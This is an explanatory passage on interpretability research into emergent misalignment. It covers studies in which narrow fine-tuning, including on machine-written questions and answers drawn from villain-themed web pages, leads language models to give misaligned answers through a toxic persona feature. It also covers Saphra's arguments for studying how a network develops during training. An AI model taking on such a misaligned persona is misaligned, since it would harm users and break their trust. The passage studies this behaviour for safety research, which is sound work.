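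Training data can still be a good source of hypotheses. In Wang and colleagues' study, models trained on obviously bad advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. Someone who had read both sets of advice might have predicted this. But the prediction would have needed checking inside the models, because the same data could have affected them in another way.

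The cause of the broad effect also remains in dispute. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a rival account on which training finds general misalignment more easily than misbehaviour in one narrow area. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that each account rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test one against another. Two models with the same pattern of activity might also work differently. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately fine-tuned models have similar patterns associated with misalignment, but that different components could be producing them.

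### From the mechanism to the training

The opposite inference is from the toxic persona feature, which responds to villains, to the claim that the model became misaligned because it had read about villains. Vetter and colleagues tested a version of this inference by searching a million web pages for those that most strongly activated 23 features known to cause misalignment. Many of the pages they found were about villainous characters, domination or manipulation, as one would expect.

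They then tidied up pages of this kind, added a suitable question to each, and fine-tuned models on them. This did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, from a model that was incoherent in about a third of its answers. But when another language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, fine-tuning on these produced misalignment in up to 11 per cent of answers, with little incoherence. Questions and answers based on random pages had a weaker effect, so the subject of the pages mattered. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the rest of the difference came from the question-and-answer format or from the style of the machine-written text.

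So the content that activates a feature is not enough by itself to make the feature dominate a model's answers. Stories about villains may still have helped form the feature, since it existed before the fine-tuning that the experiment changed. Pretraining may have given the model a villain it could imitate, and fine-tuning may have led it to answer users as that villain. Testing the first claim would require leaving such stories out of pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do. They also had to use a public collection of web pages because the makers of their models have not released the real training data.

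Changing the pretraining data may not prevent misalignment either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* mentions a study that pretrained models on four selections of data. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one least misaligned beforehand.

### Is the finished model enough?

Naomi Saphra (2023) argues in *Interpretability Creationism* that researchers often misread a network's structure because they ignore how it developed. She compares them to people who explained animals before Darwin. Europeans once admired the hospitality of birds that raised cuckoo chicks. Without knowing how the cuckoo's habits evolved, they could not easily see that the birds were being tricked.

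Saphra worries mainly about structures that look important but aren't. Some may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, left over from an early stage of training when they were useful. Others may be side effects that never had a use. Experiments on the finished network can help, but they often change only one small part at a time and so miss interactions between parts. They can also put the network in a state it never encountered in training, where it may behave erratically. She advises repeating any analysis on several saved versions of the network from earlier in training, which takes little extra work when those versions exist.

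The best argument for studying the finished model alone is that a constitutive explanation concerns only its present weights and activations. Researchers have to experiment on the current network to find out that a structure contributes nothing now, though they also need its history to call it vestigial, which implies that it once had a use. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that researchers can intervene on neural networks in ways they can't on human brains, so this experimental evidence is much easier to get than in neuroscience. The training history is also often unavailable, because few companies publish their training data or earlier versions of their models.

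Saphra concedes that one can learn from a finished network which neurons respond to which properties, just as people knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. She also says that watching a network train cannot establish causes without experiments.

One of Saphra's own examples shows why a claim about how training proceeds needs evidence from training. She and her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times and found that they fell into separate groups, some of which worked better on new kinds of text. They suspected that training could get stuck in the worse group. But the classifiers in that group might just have been slower, and might have joined the better group later. No analysis of the finished classifiers could rule this out, so they looked at earlier versions and found that some did get stuck while others moved to the better group.

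Her other example is about how a finished model works, where the training history is useful but not essential. Language models represent words as closer together when they are grammatically connected. This might reflect the grammar itself, or only the fact that words like "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more credible for some models because they learn short, familiar phrases first, and learn longer connections more easily when they can build them from those phrases. A researcher with only the finished model could instead test whether it still represents grammatically connected words as closer together when those words rarely occur together.
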